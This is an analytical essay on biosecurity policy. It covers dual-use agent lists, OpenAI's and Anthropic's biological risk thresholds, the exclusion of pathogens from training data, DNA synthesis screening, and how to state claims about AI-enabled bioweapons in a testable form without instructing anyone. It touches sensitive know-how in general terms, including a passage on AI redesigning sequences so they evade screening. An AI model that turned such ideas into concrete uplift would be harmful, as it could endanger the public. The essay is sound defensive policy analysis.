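The 2012 grid had the weaknesses of both approaches. According to the National Academies' *Policies Governing Dual-Use Research in the Life Sciences Are Fragmented*, its focus on 15 agents and seven types of experiment missed concerns in newer fields such as synthetic biology and sometimes constrained research that needed no oversight.

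The microbiologists Michael Imperiale and Arturo Casadevall went further in *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern* (2015), concluding that the idea of dual use had not clearly identified the research that might need more scrutiny. They wrote this while the 15-agent list was in force. A list can make clear which research a policy covers without making it easier to decide which of those projects are dangerous.

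The Fink committee could tolerate broad classes because research that fell into them only led to a discussion. The 2026 policy combines the broadest coverage with the heaviest penalties, so differences in how readers interpret the categories matter more than they did under the earlier rules.

### Why "non-trivial likelihood" does not settle the matter

The 2026 policy kept the 2024 policy's "non-trivial likelihood" test, which excludes barely conceivable results but does not require certainty. That leaves a wide range in between, and people can disagree about it for two reasons.

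Let q be a reviewer's estimate of the chance that an experiment will produce a listed outcome, and let t be the smallest chance that the reviewer considers non-trivial. The reviewer flags the project if

q ≥ t.

Suppose two reviewers both estimate the chance at 3%. If one counts anything above 1% as non-trivial and the other anything above 5%, they will reach opposite verdicts despite agreeing about the science. The government could prevent this by setting the threshold t at, say, 1% for everyone. The participant who wanted the graded language of intelligence reports was asking for something similar.

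A fixed threshold would not make the reviewers' estimates agree, though. If one thinks the chance is 3% and the other thinks it is 0.5%, they will still disagree, but about the biology rather than the meaning of a word. That is progress, because evidence can help with questions of biology. However, a number could also give a false impression of accuracy, since there may be no good way to tell a 0.5% chance from a 3% chance for a new experiment.

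Reviewers could improve their estimates with practice if they recorded the chance they gave each outcome and checked after the experiment whether it occurred. If the outcomes a committee rated at 10% happened about a third of the time, the committee would know it was underestimating them. Agencies could publish the totals without describing any of the experiments.

This works for predictions about what a microbe will do, but not for judging whether somebody could misuse the result to cause serious harm. Known biological attacks are too rare to show whether reviewers have worried too much or too little, and a numerical threshold for misuse would not supply the missing evidence.

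Reviewers can at least try to be consistent with one another in making that judgement. Courts apply words such as "reasonable" with some consistency because judges publish their decisions and later judges read them. Reviewers of dual-use research have had few such decisions to read. GAO reports that since June 2025, NIH has expected the institutions it funds for genetic engineering research to post their biosafety committees' minutes online, including the committees' reasoning about risk. Some institutions use the same committee to review DURC, so their minutes may gradually show how different reviewers interpret the same words.

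## How are AI developers and governments already using these lists?

AI developers use these lists to define danger thresholds and to decide what to leave out of a model's training data. Governments use them to decide which orders for synthetic DNA need closer review. Some of these uses rely on names copied from an official list, while others rely only on the method of naming a danger by its class.

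### OpenAI's thresholds for known and novel threats

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the developer of ChatGPT will handle models that could contribute to severe harm. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The framework has two thresholds for biology and chemistry, High and Critical, and a model can reach Critical in either of two ways.

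| Threshold | Who the model helps | What they could make | What OpenAI commits to |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | A "novice", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background | A known biological or chemical threat | Strong safeguards against misuse before it releases the model |
| Critical, by helping an expert | An expert | A highly dangerous novel threat | No further development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
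| Critical, by working alone | Nobody, since the model runs the tools and equipment without human intervention | A regulated or novel biological threat | The same |

Unlike the Fink committee's seven classes, these thresholds specify who might do the harm. They also set a baseline for comparison. To reach High, a model must help a novice more than unlimited access to the tools of 2021 would. The date is fixed, like the Australia Group's reference to the 2004 edition of a safety manual, so the standard stays the same as other things change. If OpenAI compared each model only with the previous one, a series of small increases could add up to a large danger without any single increase looking serious.

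OpenAI's framework refers to one official agent category, giving a threat "comparable to a novel CDC Class A biological agent" as an example of a sufficiently dangerous novel threat. CDC's term is Category A, the top group in a ranking it made for public health planning, separate from the select agent list. OpenAI uses the category only as a measure of severity, since a novel agent cannot already be on a list.

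OpenAI explains the measure a little loosely, as "high mortality, ease of transmission". CDC's criteria also include agents that are easy to spread on purpose, even if patients rarely infect one another. A reader who relied on OpenAI's explanation might therefore leave out a new toxin that CDC's criteria would place in the top group. The word "regulated" in the last row of the table presumably also refers to official lists, but OpenAI does not name them. The select agent list and the Australia Group's lists differ, so it could matter which ones OpenAI means.

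OpenAI has worried more about the first threshold than the second. Fortune (2025) reported that in June 2025 Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said AI was not yet creating completely unknown biological threats, and that the company was more concerned about people replicating things experts already knew. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* said the company expected upcoming models to reach the High threshold.

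This version of the framework dates from April 2025 and may soon be replaced. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a new version was coming. But OpenAI still linked to its 2025 announcement in *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, when it designated a model as Critical for cybersecurity for the first time. OpenAI also has a separate governance framework for its duties under Californian and European law, and notes that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently.

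### Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2

Anthropic draws a similar line between chemical and biological capabilities it labels CB-1, which relate to making "non-novel weapons", and those it labels CB-2, which relate to novel ones. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, a safety report that accompanies the model, Anthropic treats the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. It also treats the later Claude Sonnet 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities.

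According to the notes in *CB Threat Models*, a model meets CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering, to create or obtain and then deploy a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage. Anthropic's definition keeps the idea of a known threat, but it doesn't name any agents or cite an official list, so readers have to decide which threats are known.

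Anthropic reworded its CB-2 threshold in version 3.3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, according to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' published terms. The earlier description focused on assisting moderately resourced teams with expert backing. The new one focuses on whether a model could functionally replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification.

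The two wordings could lead to different verdicts on the same model, because a model might greatly help a team of experts without being able to replace any of them. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, reproduced in *Claude Fable 5*, describes something close to this case. Anthropic concluded that the model did not cross CB-2, but called this a "much less clear judgment" than for earlier models and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". That finding would seem to put the model at or near the threshold under the earlier wording, but it is not enough under the new one.

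Anthropic later decided that Mythos 5.1 did not cross CB-2 either. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, criticised the reliance on labour-intensive evaluations and noted that the newest automated CB-2 test known to its reviewers dated from May. A threshold based on replacing the world's best specialists is bound to be hard to test, because few people are qualified to judge the answers and no official list describes what those specialists know.

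### Between known and novel

The split between known and novel threats roughly follows the older one between agent lists, which cover what people have already identified, and outcome categories, which can include something new.

But many of the experiments in the outcome categories start with a known agent and give it a new property. In the invented project from the 2012 grid, for example, a listed bacterium becomes resistant to treatment. The bacterium is known, but the resistant strain may never have existed before. Neither company's definition makes clear whether that strain counts as a known threat or a novel one. If it is novel, helping a novice make it also falls outside the literal wording of OpenAI's High threshold, even though a novice who could make it would be more alarming than one who could make only the ordinary strain.

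OpenAI's two thresholds also don't cover experts who get help with known threats. The High threshold concerns novices, and the Critical threshold covers experts only for novel threats. This may be reasonable, since experts can already do more without help, but a reader who learns only that a model is below both thresholds might wrongly assume that it gives experts no useful help.

Governments have found ways to avoid such gaps. The select agent rules cover modified forms of anything on the list, so a new property does not take an organism outside them. A proposal from the US Treasury combines a list with an open category. According to National Law Review's *Treasury Proposes to Include Biotechnology as Prohibited Technology under COINS Act*, the department wants to bar Americans from certain dealings with foreign persons who engineer biological systems to produce or enhance particular export-controlled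 agents and toxins, or novel ones "capable of similar effects". The rule would apply whether or not an altered agent counted as new, but someone would still have to judge whether its effects were similar. The Treasury published the proposal on 26 October 2026 and is taking comments until 7 December.

### Leaving listed agents out of training data

Developers of specialised biological models have used the lists more directly, to remove material from training data. ESM3, a model from the company EvolutionaryScale, generates proteins, the molecules that carry out most functions in living cells. *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (Hayes et al., 2025) describes the precautions taken for the openly released version. The developers removed protein sequences unique to viruses, as well as sequences from the agents and toxins on the select agent list. They also restricted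 the model's response to keywords about viruses and toxins.

For Evo 2, a model of DNA from across the living world, the nonprofit Arc Institute used a broad taxonomic class instead. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (Brixi et al., 2025) reports that the training data excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals, plants and fungi. The model performed poorly on those viruses, which is some evidence that the exclusion had the intended effect.

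A rule that excludes viruses as a broad class is simple to apply and covers viruses that no official has listed, but it also removes many harmless viruses and data that could help researchers design vaccines. It doesn't cover dangerous bacteria or toxins, which account for many entries on the select agent list. EvolutionaryScale covered some of these by adding the select agent list to its exclusion of viruses, but this works only for the bacteria and toxins that officials have identified.

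Both teams named the groups they had left out, so outsiders can understand and criticise the rule. Publishing the rule reveals very little, because the categories were already public and the choice of viruses is obvious. But the disclosure applies only to the model as its developers released it. Anyone who downloads an open model can train it further on other data, and a regulator can't tell what a modified copy can do from a statement about the original data.

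To apply an agent list to training data made up of sequences, a developer has to work out which sequences belong to each name on the list and how close a match must be to count. Two developers could therefore both truthfully claim to have excluded the select agents but have removed different data.

### How DNA screening moved from names to functions

Companies that make DNA to order have dealt with this conversion for longer. A customer sends a sequence as text, and the company compares it with sequences from known pathogens and toxins before deciding whether to make it. If the company finds a match, it asks who the customer is and how the DNA will be used.

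HHS guidance from 2010 defined a sequence of concern mainly by the select agent list. Companies filling foreign orders also had to consider the Commerce Control List, which contains the Australia Group's biological entries. The federal screening framework of 2024 started from the same two lists. A sequence counted if its closest match was a listed agent or toxin, unless it also occurred in something unlisted, so a gene that a listed bacterium shares with its harmless relatives did not count. The Australia Group's controls on genetic elements similarly require a gene to be specific to the listed organism.

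The 2024 framework was also due to go beyond the lists on 13 October 2026, when companies would have to identify sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, whether or not they resemble anything on a government list. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, describes this as a shift "from resemblance to function". Eleven days before the deadline, the government had not issued the guidance it had promised on how to identify such sequences.

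The case for the change is that AI makes comparisons with known sequences less reliable. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack argues that AI tools can redesign a sequence so that it keeps a dangerous function but looks less like anything in a database. Gammack's company makes synthetic DNA and would benefit from rules that also bind competitors who skip screening, but the technical point doesn't depend on this. Screening against a list of agents relies on identifying what a sequence came from, and a designed sequence may not have come from any organism.

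It is much harder to recognise what a sequence does than what it resembles. In 2010 the National Research Council committee thought predictions of function from sequence were too uncertain to base regulation on. Screening requires somewhat less certainty, because a flagged order leads to questions rather than a prosecution, and a company can start with sequences that scientists have already linked to disease. But without guidance, companies would have drawn the line in different places, much as participants in the Reno workshop expected universities to.

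### The November 2026 screening policy

The government replaced the 2024 framework on 5 November 2026, about three weeks after the new definition was due. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* reports that the replacement came 15 months after the deadline in President Trump's May 2025 executive order, which had called for the framework to be revised or replaced. Accounts differ on whether the framework still applied in the meantime. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* says the administration dropped it in 2025, while Ram still treated its October deadline as binding.

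Under the new policy, anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. The same goes for benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA inside a laboratory. As NTI explains, a certified supplier has to:

1. put every order above a short minimum length through screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified;
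2. check who the customer is;
3. report flagged orders to the authorities;
4. keep records for at least eight years.

A benchtop machine must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

NIST will maintain a list and an algorithm for determining sequences of concern. This partly solves the problem of inconsistency, since suppliers will no longer each have to interpret the government's definition. NIST will also test screeners and suppliers by trying to get past them, whereas the old system relied on companies to vouch for themselves.

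A list of sequences chosen by function would be more sensitive than the select agent list if NIST published it in full. Naming a pathogen shows that officials worry about it, but listing the sequences that make it dangerous would show which parts of it matter. On the six-step scale, the sequence list would be closer to a method than the name, which is a pointer. A verified algorithm could avoid this problem, because a supplier can use it to check an order without studying the reasons for the result. But scientists could then have more trouble challenging a mistaken entry.

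Biosecurity experts cautiously welcomed the policy, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese report on *Science*'s coverage. Drew Endy of Stanford University considered the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but was unsure whether NIST would get enough money to do so much work so quickly. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology thought the policy would make misuse harder, but found some key language vague and objected to the minimum length. Gronvall, who also criticised the July research policy, worried that the government was concentrating on synthetic DNA while other routes to a dangerous pathogen stayed open.

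The policy does not apply to privately funded laboratories. Bills in both chambers of Congress would extend screening, and NTI wants lawmakers to combine them into one law that covers every supplier. In June 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic were among the signers of an open letter asking for mandatory screening and record-keeping, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that US rules may also influence suppliers abroad who want American customers.

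### Proposals to adapt the outcome categories

Academic researchers have proposed borrowing more from dual-use policy than AI companies have. In the closest adaptation, *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2025) replace the "research" in "dual-use research of concern" with "capabilities", and start from the kinds of experiment that biologists already treat with caution. If an experiment that makes a pathogen more transmissible deserves review, so does a model's ability to help someone do the same. They want developers to test for such abilities before releasing a model, and to prioritize those that could lead to very large-scale harm, such as a pandemic.

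This scheme derives directly from the seven outcomes, but it is narrower because it emphasizes pandemics. An outcome that could ruin a harvest or poison a small number of people would matter less. The scheme is also harder to apply because it covers capabilities rather than research. An experiment either produces a more transmissible microbe or does not, while models can predict transmissibility with varying accuracy. Someone therefore has to decide what level of accuracy is too high, since the outcome category does not set a threshold. The NSABB faced a similar problem in 2006, when it added a separate test of how directly others could misapply the research.

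In *Dual use concerns of generative AI and large language models*, Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2024) propose applying the DURC framework to language models in general, with its criteria redefined for AI. They think its record in biology shows both strengths and weaknesses. They also see political value in the DURC label, because it would make society more aware of what these models can do.

Their proposal is less closely related to the seven outcomes. Host range and resistance to treatment are properties of a microbe, and have no obvious equivalent in a chatbot that might also help with fraud or propaganda. The structure around the outcomes carries over more easily. Researchers single out a small part of a large field, apply a test of foreseeable misuse, and then weigh the risks against the benefits. But much of the precision of the biological policies came from the outcomes. Without a comparable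 set for AI, a reviewer would have to rely on words such as "reasonably" and "directly", which biologists found hard to interpret even with the categories to help them.

A 2026 proposal for biosecurity data levels would apply graded controls to the data used to train biological models. It is based on biosafety levels, under which laboratories take stricter precautions with more dangerous microbes. Most biological data would stay open, and the tightest controls would apply to the small amount that could teach a model the most about dangerous properties of pathogens. The proposal also draws on the outcome categories, which help to identify these properties, but it uses them to sort data instead of experiments.

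Data levels could be more selective than the exclusions for ESM3 and Evo 2, since a viral genome that has been public for decades does not need the same treatment as new measurements of what makes a virus spread. They would also apply before a developer starts training, when controls can still make a difference. But a public ranking of data by danger would show people what to look for, as Tier 1 of the select agent list does, and access controls would have to be good enough to make up for that. An inventory would also be a poor way to detect theft, because data, unlike stored samples, can be copied without anything going missing.

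Two other scientists, Alexander Norman and Dalan Bailey, suggest more generally that policies on dual-use research should take account of AI. Their *Nature* article, which Homeland Security Newswire summarises, also stresses the benefits to society of genetically modifying viruses.

### Computation under the July 2026 policy

The US research policy of July 2026 takes account of AI mainly by distinguishing between designing an organism and making one. It exempts purely computational research, even the use of models and software "to design novel forms of biological agents", unless the work involves foreign entities of concern. The policy does apply if a proposal includes plans to create or modify an agent based on computational results, and the agent would meet the definition of dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) or potential DGOF research.

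Suppose the invented team with the animal virus uses an AI model to predict whether an altered strain could infect people. The prediction alone is not prohibited. If the team then asks for federal money to make the strain, the proposal faces the same test as any other laboratory work, even though the idea came from a computer. By October 2027, a federally funded team that orders the DNA will also have to use a supplier that screens the order.

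Drawing the line here is practical, because a design cannot infect anyone until somebody makes it, and a ban on computational biology would affect a huge amount of harmless research. But it fits poorly with the rest of the policy, since a laboratory experiment could lose its funding because its results would be an information hazard, while a computational study that produced equally hazardous information could keep its funding. The Fink report overlooked research done at a desk. The 2026 policy mentions such research but deliberately leaves most of it unrestricted.

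It is less clear whether computational projects are exempt from review. Institutions must evaluate all their life sciences research against the policy's definitions, and the policy counts bioinformatics, the computational analysis of biological data, as life sciences research. But DGOF research has to be research "with a biological agent", which a sequence on a computer presumably is not. So an institution probably must review such a project but will usually find that the restrictions do not apply.

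For unforeseen developments that the line does not cover, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy is to convene an interagency group to monitor advances where biology and AI meet, including purely computational research. Nextgov describes the group as a new oversight body that will review how people use and develop the technology, but the policy only assigns it monitoring, sets no deadline for its first meeting, and gives it no power to stop a project. The government must review the policy at least every four years, and those reviews should consider new risks from emerging technology.

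## How can a claim about AI and biological weapons be specific without instructing?

Nobody can test the familiar warning that "AI could soon help terrorists make bioweapons," because it has no deadline and most of its words cover many different cases. David Manheim, founder of the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, told Transformer that "AI bio is not one thing, and biorisk is not one thing."

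Experts' public warnings are often only a little more exact. In The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety anticipates "potentially" another disruption like the July hack of the AI company Hugging Face, or "a real societal-scale bioweapon incident in the next year". He gives a deadline, which many warnings lack. But a quiet year would not prove him wrong, because he gives no probability, and people could disagree about whether an incident was "societal-scale". (A newspaper may also have shortened what he said.)

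The official lists suggest a better procedure, described below. It is an inference from the four precedents. No official body has adopted it, and nobody has tested how well it works.

### Two questions for each added detail

The writer starts with the vague claim, adds one detail at a time, and asks two questions about each:

- Does it make the claim easier to refute?
- Does it tell an attacker anything that is absent from the official list the claim cites?

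A claim should include details that help critics and tell attackers nothing new, but not details that tell attackers something new without helping critics. The writer can also cut words such as "unprecedented" and "sophisticated" as padding, because they help neither group.

The difficult details are those that help both critics and attackers. The writer should look for a less specific version that critics could still test. If there is none, the writer should share the detail only with a confidential reviewer.

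Checking a claim against a public list is only a minimum standard. A newspaper article reaches many people who would never open the Code of Federal Regulations, so repeating a name from the list can still be an attention hazard. It is therefore better to cite a whole list or category than to name one entry.

### Rewriting the claim

The table adds nine details to the original warning. All the numbers and dates are invented.

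| Detail | Invented wording | Easier to refute? | New to an attacker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | Science graduates with no laboratory training, in groups of up to five | Yes, because a trial can recruit similar people | No |
| Category | Any agent on the select agent list of 1 November 2026 that threatens people | Yes, because an agent is either on the list or not | No |
| Stage of work | Laboratory work, as opposed to planning, buying materials or carrying out an attack | Yes, because it shows what to test | Not on the list, but obvious |
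| Baseline | The same kind of people with the internet but no AI models | Yes, because it supplies a control group | No |
| Size of the uplift | The share who succeed rises from 5% to at least 15% | Yes, because a smaller rise would count against the claim | A little |
| Casualties | Between 10,000 and 1 million deaths | Yes, but only if there is an attack | No |
| Date | During 2028 | Yes, because the claim can now expire | No |
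| Probability | 1% | Only slightly | No |
| Judge | A panel that both sides accept in advance | Yes, because nobody can reinterpret the claim afterwards | No |

The limit of five people comes from *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), which defines a lone wolf as an individual or very small group acting without direction from a terrorist organisation or a state. Aum Shinrikyo falls outside that definition because more than five of its members worked on weapons. Neither sceptics nor supporters of the claim can therefore cite the cult's failures or attacks as evidence.

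The category needs a date because the select agent list changes. It also needs to fit the harm, so the wording leaves out the animal and plant diseases on the list, which could ruin farms without killing anyone directly. Because the claim cites a list, it would not cover an epidemic that somebody used AI to cause with an unlisted virus. A writer more worried about experts creating something new could use an outcome category instead, such as research that increases transmissibility. The claim should not link one named agent to one outcome, as some of the Fink report's examples did.

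A different baseline can change what a trial measures. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which ten novices used the company's model, Beam, and ten used another company's model, Kimi K3, to write a plan for making a dangerous virus. This comparison could help Reflection decide whether releasing Beam would add to the help people can already get, but it could not show how much either model adds to an ordinary internet search. The trial involved no laboratory work, and its results were not statistically significant. One person earned about 85% of the Kimi group's combined score, so the comparison depended heavily on that person.

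The size of the uplift is the only detail in the table that gives an attacker some encouragement. An attacker could infer from it that AI help is worth having, whereas the select agent list contains nothing about how hard its agents are to make. Al-Zawahiri took up biological weapons after hearing a similar claim that they were easy to make. But without a figure, no trial could count against the claim about AI. The writer can limit the hazard by giving one figure for the laboratory work as a whole and not naming the model that helps most.

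That figure should also include the starting and end points. "AI triples the success rate" could describe a rise from 5% to 15% or from 0.1% to 0.3%, and fifty times as many additional people would succeed in the first case as in the second.

Casualty figures can do harm if the writer exaggerates them for effect, as critics accused William Cohen of doing with his bag of sugar. A minimum death toll is more useful because it defines which events count. Righetti counts an outbreak as an epidemic if it kills more than 10,000 people within three years, while some surveys of experts use a minimum of 100,000. An attack that killed 50,000 people would meet only Righetti's definition.

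The panel that judges the claim may have the hardest job. After an outbreak, investigators might argue for years about whether it was deliberate, and might never learn whether the culprit used an AI model. The claim should state in advance what happens if the panel cannot decide. For example, the two sides might agree to treat the claim as unresolved if the panel has not reached a verdict after three years.

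### Where to stop

A critic might object that "laboratory work" is too broad and ask which task AI makes easier, and for which biological agent. Answering would make the claim easier to refute, because a laboratory could test one task much faster than a whole sequence.

But an attacker would also learn from the answer where AI help is most valuable, which is not on the select agent list. Each part of the answer might look harmless, because the agent's name is public and textbooks describe the tasks, but an attacker would otherwise have to discover the connection between them. A coarser version, such as "AI helps with at least one task", would be safe but would hardly help the critic, so the explanation should stop here.

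The same reasoning applies to some kinds of evidence. A transcript in which a model gives a novice correct and dangerous advice might be the best proof of the claim, but it would also give that advice to anyone who read it.

### One claim about ability and one about attacks

With all nine details in place, the sentence makes two claims, which are easier to judge separately. The numbers are still invented:

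- A randomised trial in 2028 will find that AI models raise the share of untrained science graduates who complete harmless stand-ins for the laboratory work from about 5% to at least 15%, compared with the internet alone.
- There is a 1% chance that during 2028, a group of up to five such people will use an AI model to make a listed agent and kill between 10,000 and 1 million people with it.

A large enough trial can refute the claim about ability. If the true rates are 5% and 15%, a trial would need about 150 people in each group to detect the difference nine times out of ten, according to the standard formula for comparing two percentages. The claim should include this minimum, because otherwise its supporters could dismiss any disappointing result by saying the trial was too small.

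The claim about attacks is much harder to refute. If the yearly probability is p and the years are independent, the chance of n years without such an attack is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose a sceptic puts the yearly probability at 0.15% instead of 1%. The chance of 20 years without such an event would be about 97% if the sceptic is right and 82% if the claimant is right. Twenty years without one would therefore be only weak evidence against the claim.

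Stating the probability is still useful, because a government has to decide how much to spend on prevention. It also shows how much two people disagree, which a phrase like "serious risk" hides. But critics will learn more by examining the reasons behind the number than by waiting to see what happens.

Righetti has published a claim that is specific without instructing. He estimates that if AI models raised by 10 percentage points the share of science and engineering graduates able to make a virus of a certain complexity, and also helped them plan an attack, the yearly probability of an epidemic from a lone-wolf attack would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. This is equivalent to about 12,000 additional expected deaths a year. The estimate assumes that nobody takes further precautions.

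Righetti defines the first half of his condition in terms of a randomised trial, so a trial could establish whether it holds. His estimate of what would follow depends largely on judgement, and he gives wide ranges. His 90% range for the higher figure is 0.15% to 13%, and the lower end equals his central estimate for the world without such help. Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, reviewed the work. Their median estimates were somewhat lower, at 0.1% and 0.6%. Anyone who disagrees with him can identify the assumption they reject and put in their own number.

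### A trial that is exact about its design and outcome

The claim about ability closely resembles the real Active Site trial that Transformer summarised. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The participants worked in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They received only safety training and a short course on using AI models.

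The tasks modelled the work of building a virus from a known genetic sequence, but used harmless materials. Before the work began, Hong and colleagues registered their main measure of success, which was completing all three tasks in a core sequence. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from. Four people in the AI group succeeded (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%).

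This account includes most of the details in the table, but no casualty range or probability of attack, because a trial of skills cannot measure either. An advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the ethical risks of publication and authorised it.

Exact reporting also lets a reader see how much the result rules out. Hong and colleagues calculate a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62 for the ratio between the two success rates. For the models in the trial, the result therefore counts against a tripling of the success rate, as in the invented claim, but is compatible with a doubling.

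The interval is wide because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the sequence. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that with about 6% succeeding, one or two lucky participants can swing the result. Given the internet group's success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

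The AI group had a higher success rate in four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant in the full sample. When Hong and colleagues combined the data from all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had registered in advance. Together, the results suggest that mid-2025 models did not help novices dramatically but may have helped them modestly.

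The models are now the main reason for caution. The trial began with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and developers have released several generations since. The researchers used versions without the safety classifiers that normally screen dangerous requests, so the trial measured the models' capabilities rather than what the public versions would allow. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*, a later analysis of the transcripts by SecureBio and RAND found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice. This means bad advice held the novices back as well as a lack of tacit knowledge, and newer models that make fewer mistakes might help novices more.

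The trial was also easier than a real attempt because participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the separate tasks into one project. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, stresses in a post by one of the trial's senior authors that the trial directly addressed only one threat, novices doing laboratory work. Measuring how much AI helps teams of experts design something new would take different and much harder trials. The trial therefore doesn't support the claim "A trial proved that AI can't help people make bioweapons", which is as vague as the warning it is meant to answer.

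The post proposes running such trials about twice a year and using the results to check the quicker tests that developers run on each new model. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, but the post calls a shortage of skilled people a bigger obstacle than money. Reflection reports that its own laboratory trials are in their early stages.

### Predictions that failed, and what people learned

Forecasts are more evidence that dated claims about ability can fail quickly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 superforecasters predicted how AI would affect the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert gave such an epidemic a 0.3% chance in 2028, or 1.5% if an AI model matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

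Most participants expected models to reach that level only after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio found that o3 had reached it by April 2025. The forecast about ability had failed within months, and showing this did not require an epidemic.

Forecasters had underestimated how soon AI would do well on a written test, but they overestimated how much it would help people in a laboratory. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists to predict the result of Active Site's trial. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core sequence. Virologists were furthest off, with median forecasts of 30% and 40%.

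These errors were informative because the forecasts contained numbers. A virologist who had said only that AI "could help novices" could have claimed to be right about both results.

Learning the trial's result changed opinions about the danger only slightly. Of the 65 people who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate of the probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues count laboratory accidents as "human-caused", so these figures cover more than terrorism.

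Parry and colleagues also asked how future results would change estimates of the outbreak risk. The median estimate would rise to 0.7% if, in a repeat of the trial, 25% of an AI group succeeded and only 5% of an internet group did. Anyone who makes a claim about AI and biological weapons could likewise state, before a trial, how each possible result would change their mind.

People may not keep such commitments. The experts in the earlier survey said the risk would be five times as high once a model passed the virology test. After a model had passed it, Parry and colleagues surveyed a different group, and the median estimate was still 0.3%. The two surveys are not strictly comparable, because the later one included more superforecasters and counted outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage. Asking the same people again would be more informative.

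### Lists mark what needs review, not what is likely

Critics could object that the analogy is based on a misunderstanding of the lists. Neither the Fink committee's classes nor the select agent list measures how likely an attack is, but when a claim uses an official name from one of them, its probability may seem to have official support too.

This is a good reason to borrow only the definition. In the rewritten claim, the select agent list determines which agents count, while the 1% probability needs other evidence. The writer should present the two separately and give the source of each, so that a reader who rejects the probability can still accept the category.

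### The lists govern people who follow rules

Researchers declare their experiments and exporters apply for licences, but terrorists do neither. No inspector can check a claim about what unknown attackers will do with a chatbot.

The definitions still work because a pathogen is on the list no matter who holds it. Most of the people who need to act on the claim belong to groups that already use such lists, including AI developers, DNA suppliers and government agencies. The lists can also take misuse into account, as the Australia Group does when it considers past weapons use in choosing items.

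To replace the inspector, the writer has to tie the claim to people someone can observe. Volunteers in a trial are the obvious choice, which is another reason to separate claims about ability from claims about attacks. They are an imperfect substitute for determined attackers, who might work for longer than eight weeks or have a skilled friend.

More seriously, officials sometimes leave an item off a list because controlling it would be impractical. That makes sense for a rule, but an attacker can still use the item. A writer who relies on a list should therefore say that the claim covers only part of the danger.

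### News that a model can do something may be dangerous

An outcome category such as "increases transmissibility" reveals little, but a claim that a particular AI model can help a novice achieve that outcome might reveal a great deal, and it would identify the tool to use. The category is at the third step of the six-step scale, and the claim is at the fifth.

This objection is the most damaging because it exposes a weakness in the two-question test. The official lists contain no information about AI models, so almost any positive finding about a model would be absent from them. Applied strictly, the test would rule out stating any such finding.

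One way is to report such a finding in less detail. "Models released this year raise novices' success rate by at least ten percentage points" is enough for a regulator, who does not need the public statement to include which model did best or on which task. Some developers already announce that a model has reached a threshold for helping novices with known threats, so a similar statement from someone else reveals little new. The first announcement that a model can help create a new kind of threat would deserve more caution.

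The researchers can also reduce the hazard by telling the developer first and publishing once it has strengthened its safeguards. The delay would be shorter if companies developed safeguards before a trial showed that they needed them, as METR's post recommends. But delaying publication helps much less if anyone can download the model, because the developer can't add safeguards to copies that people already have.

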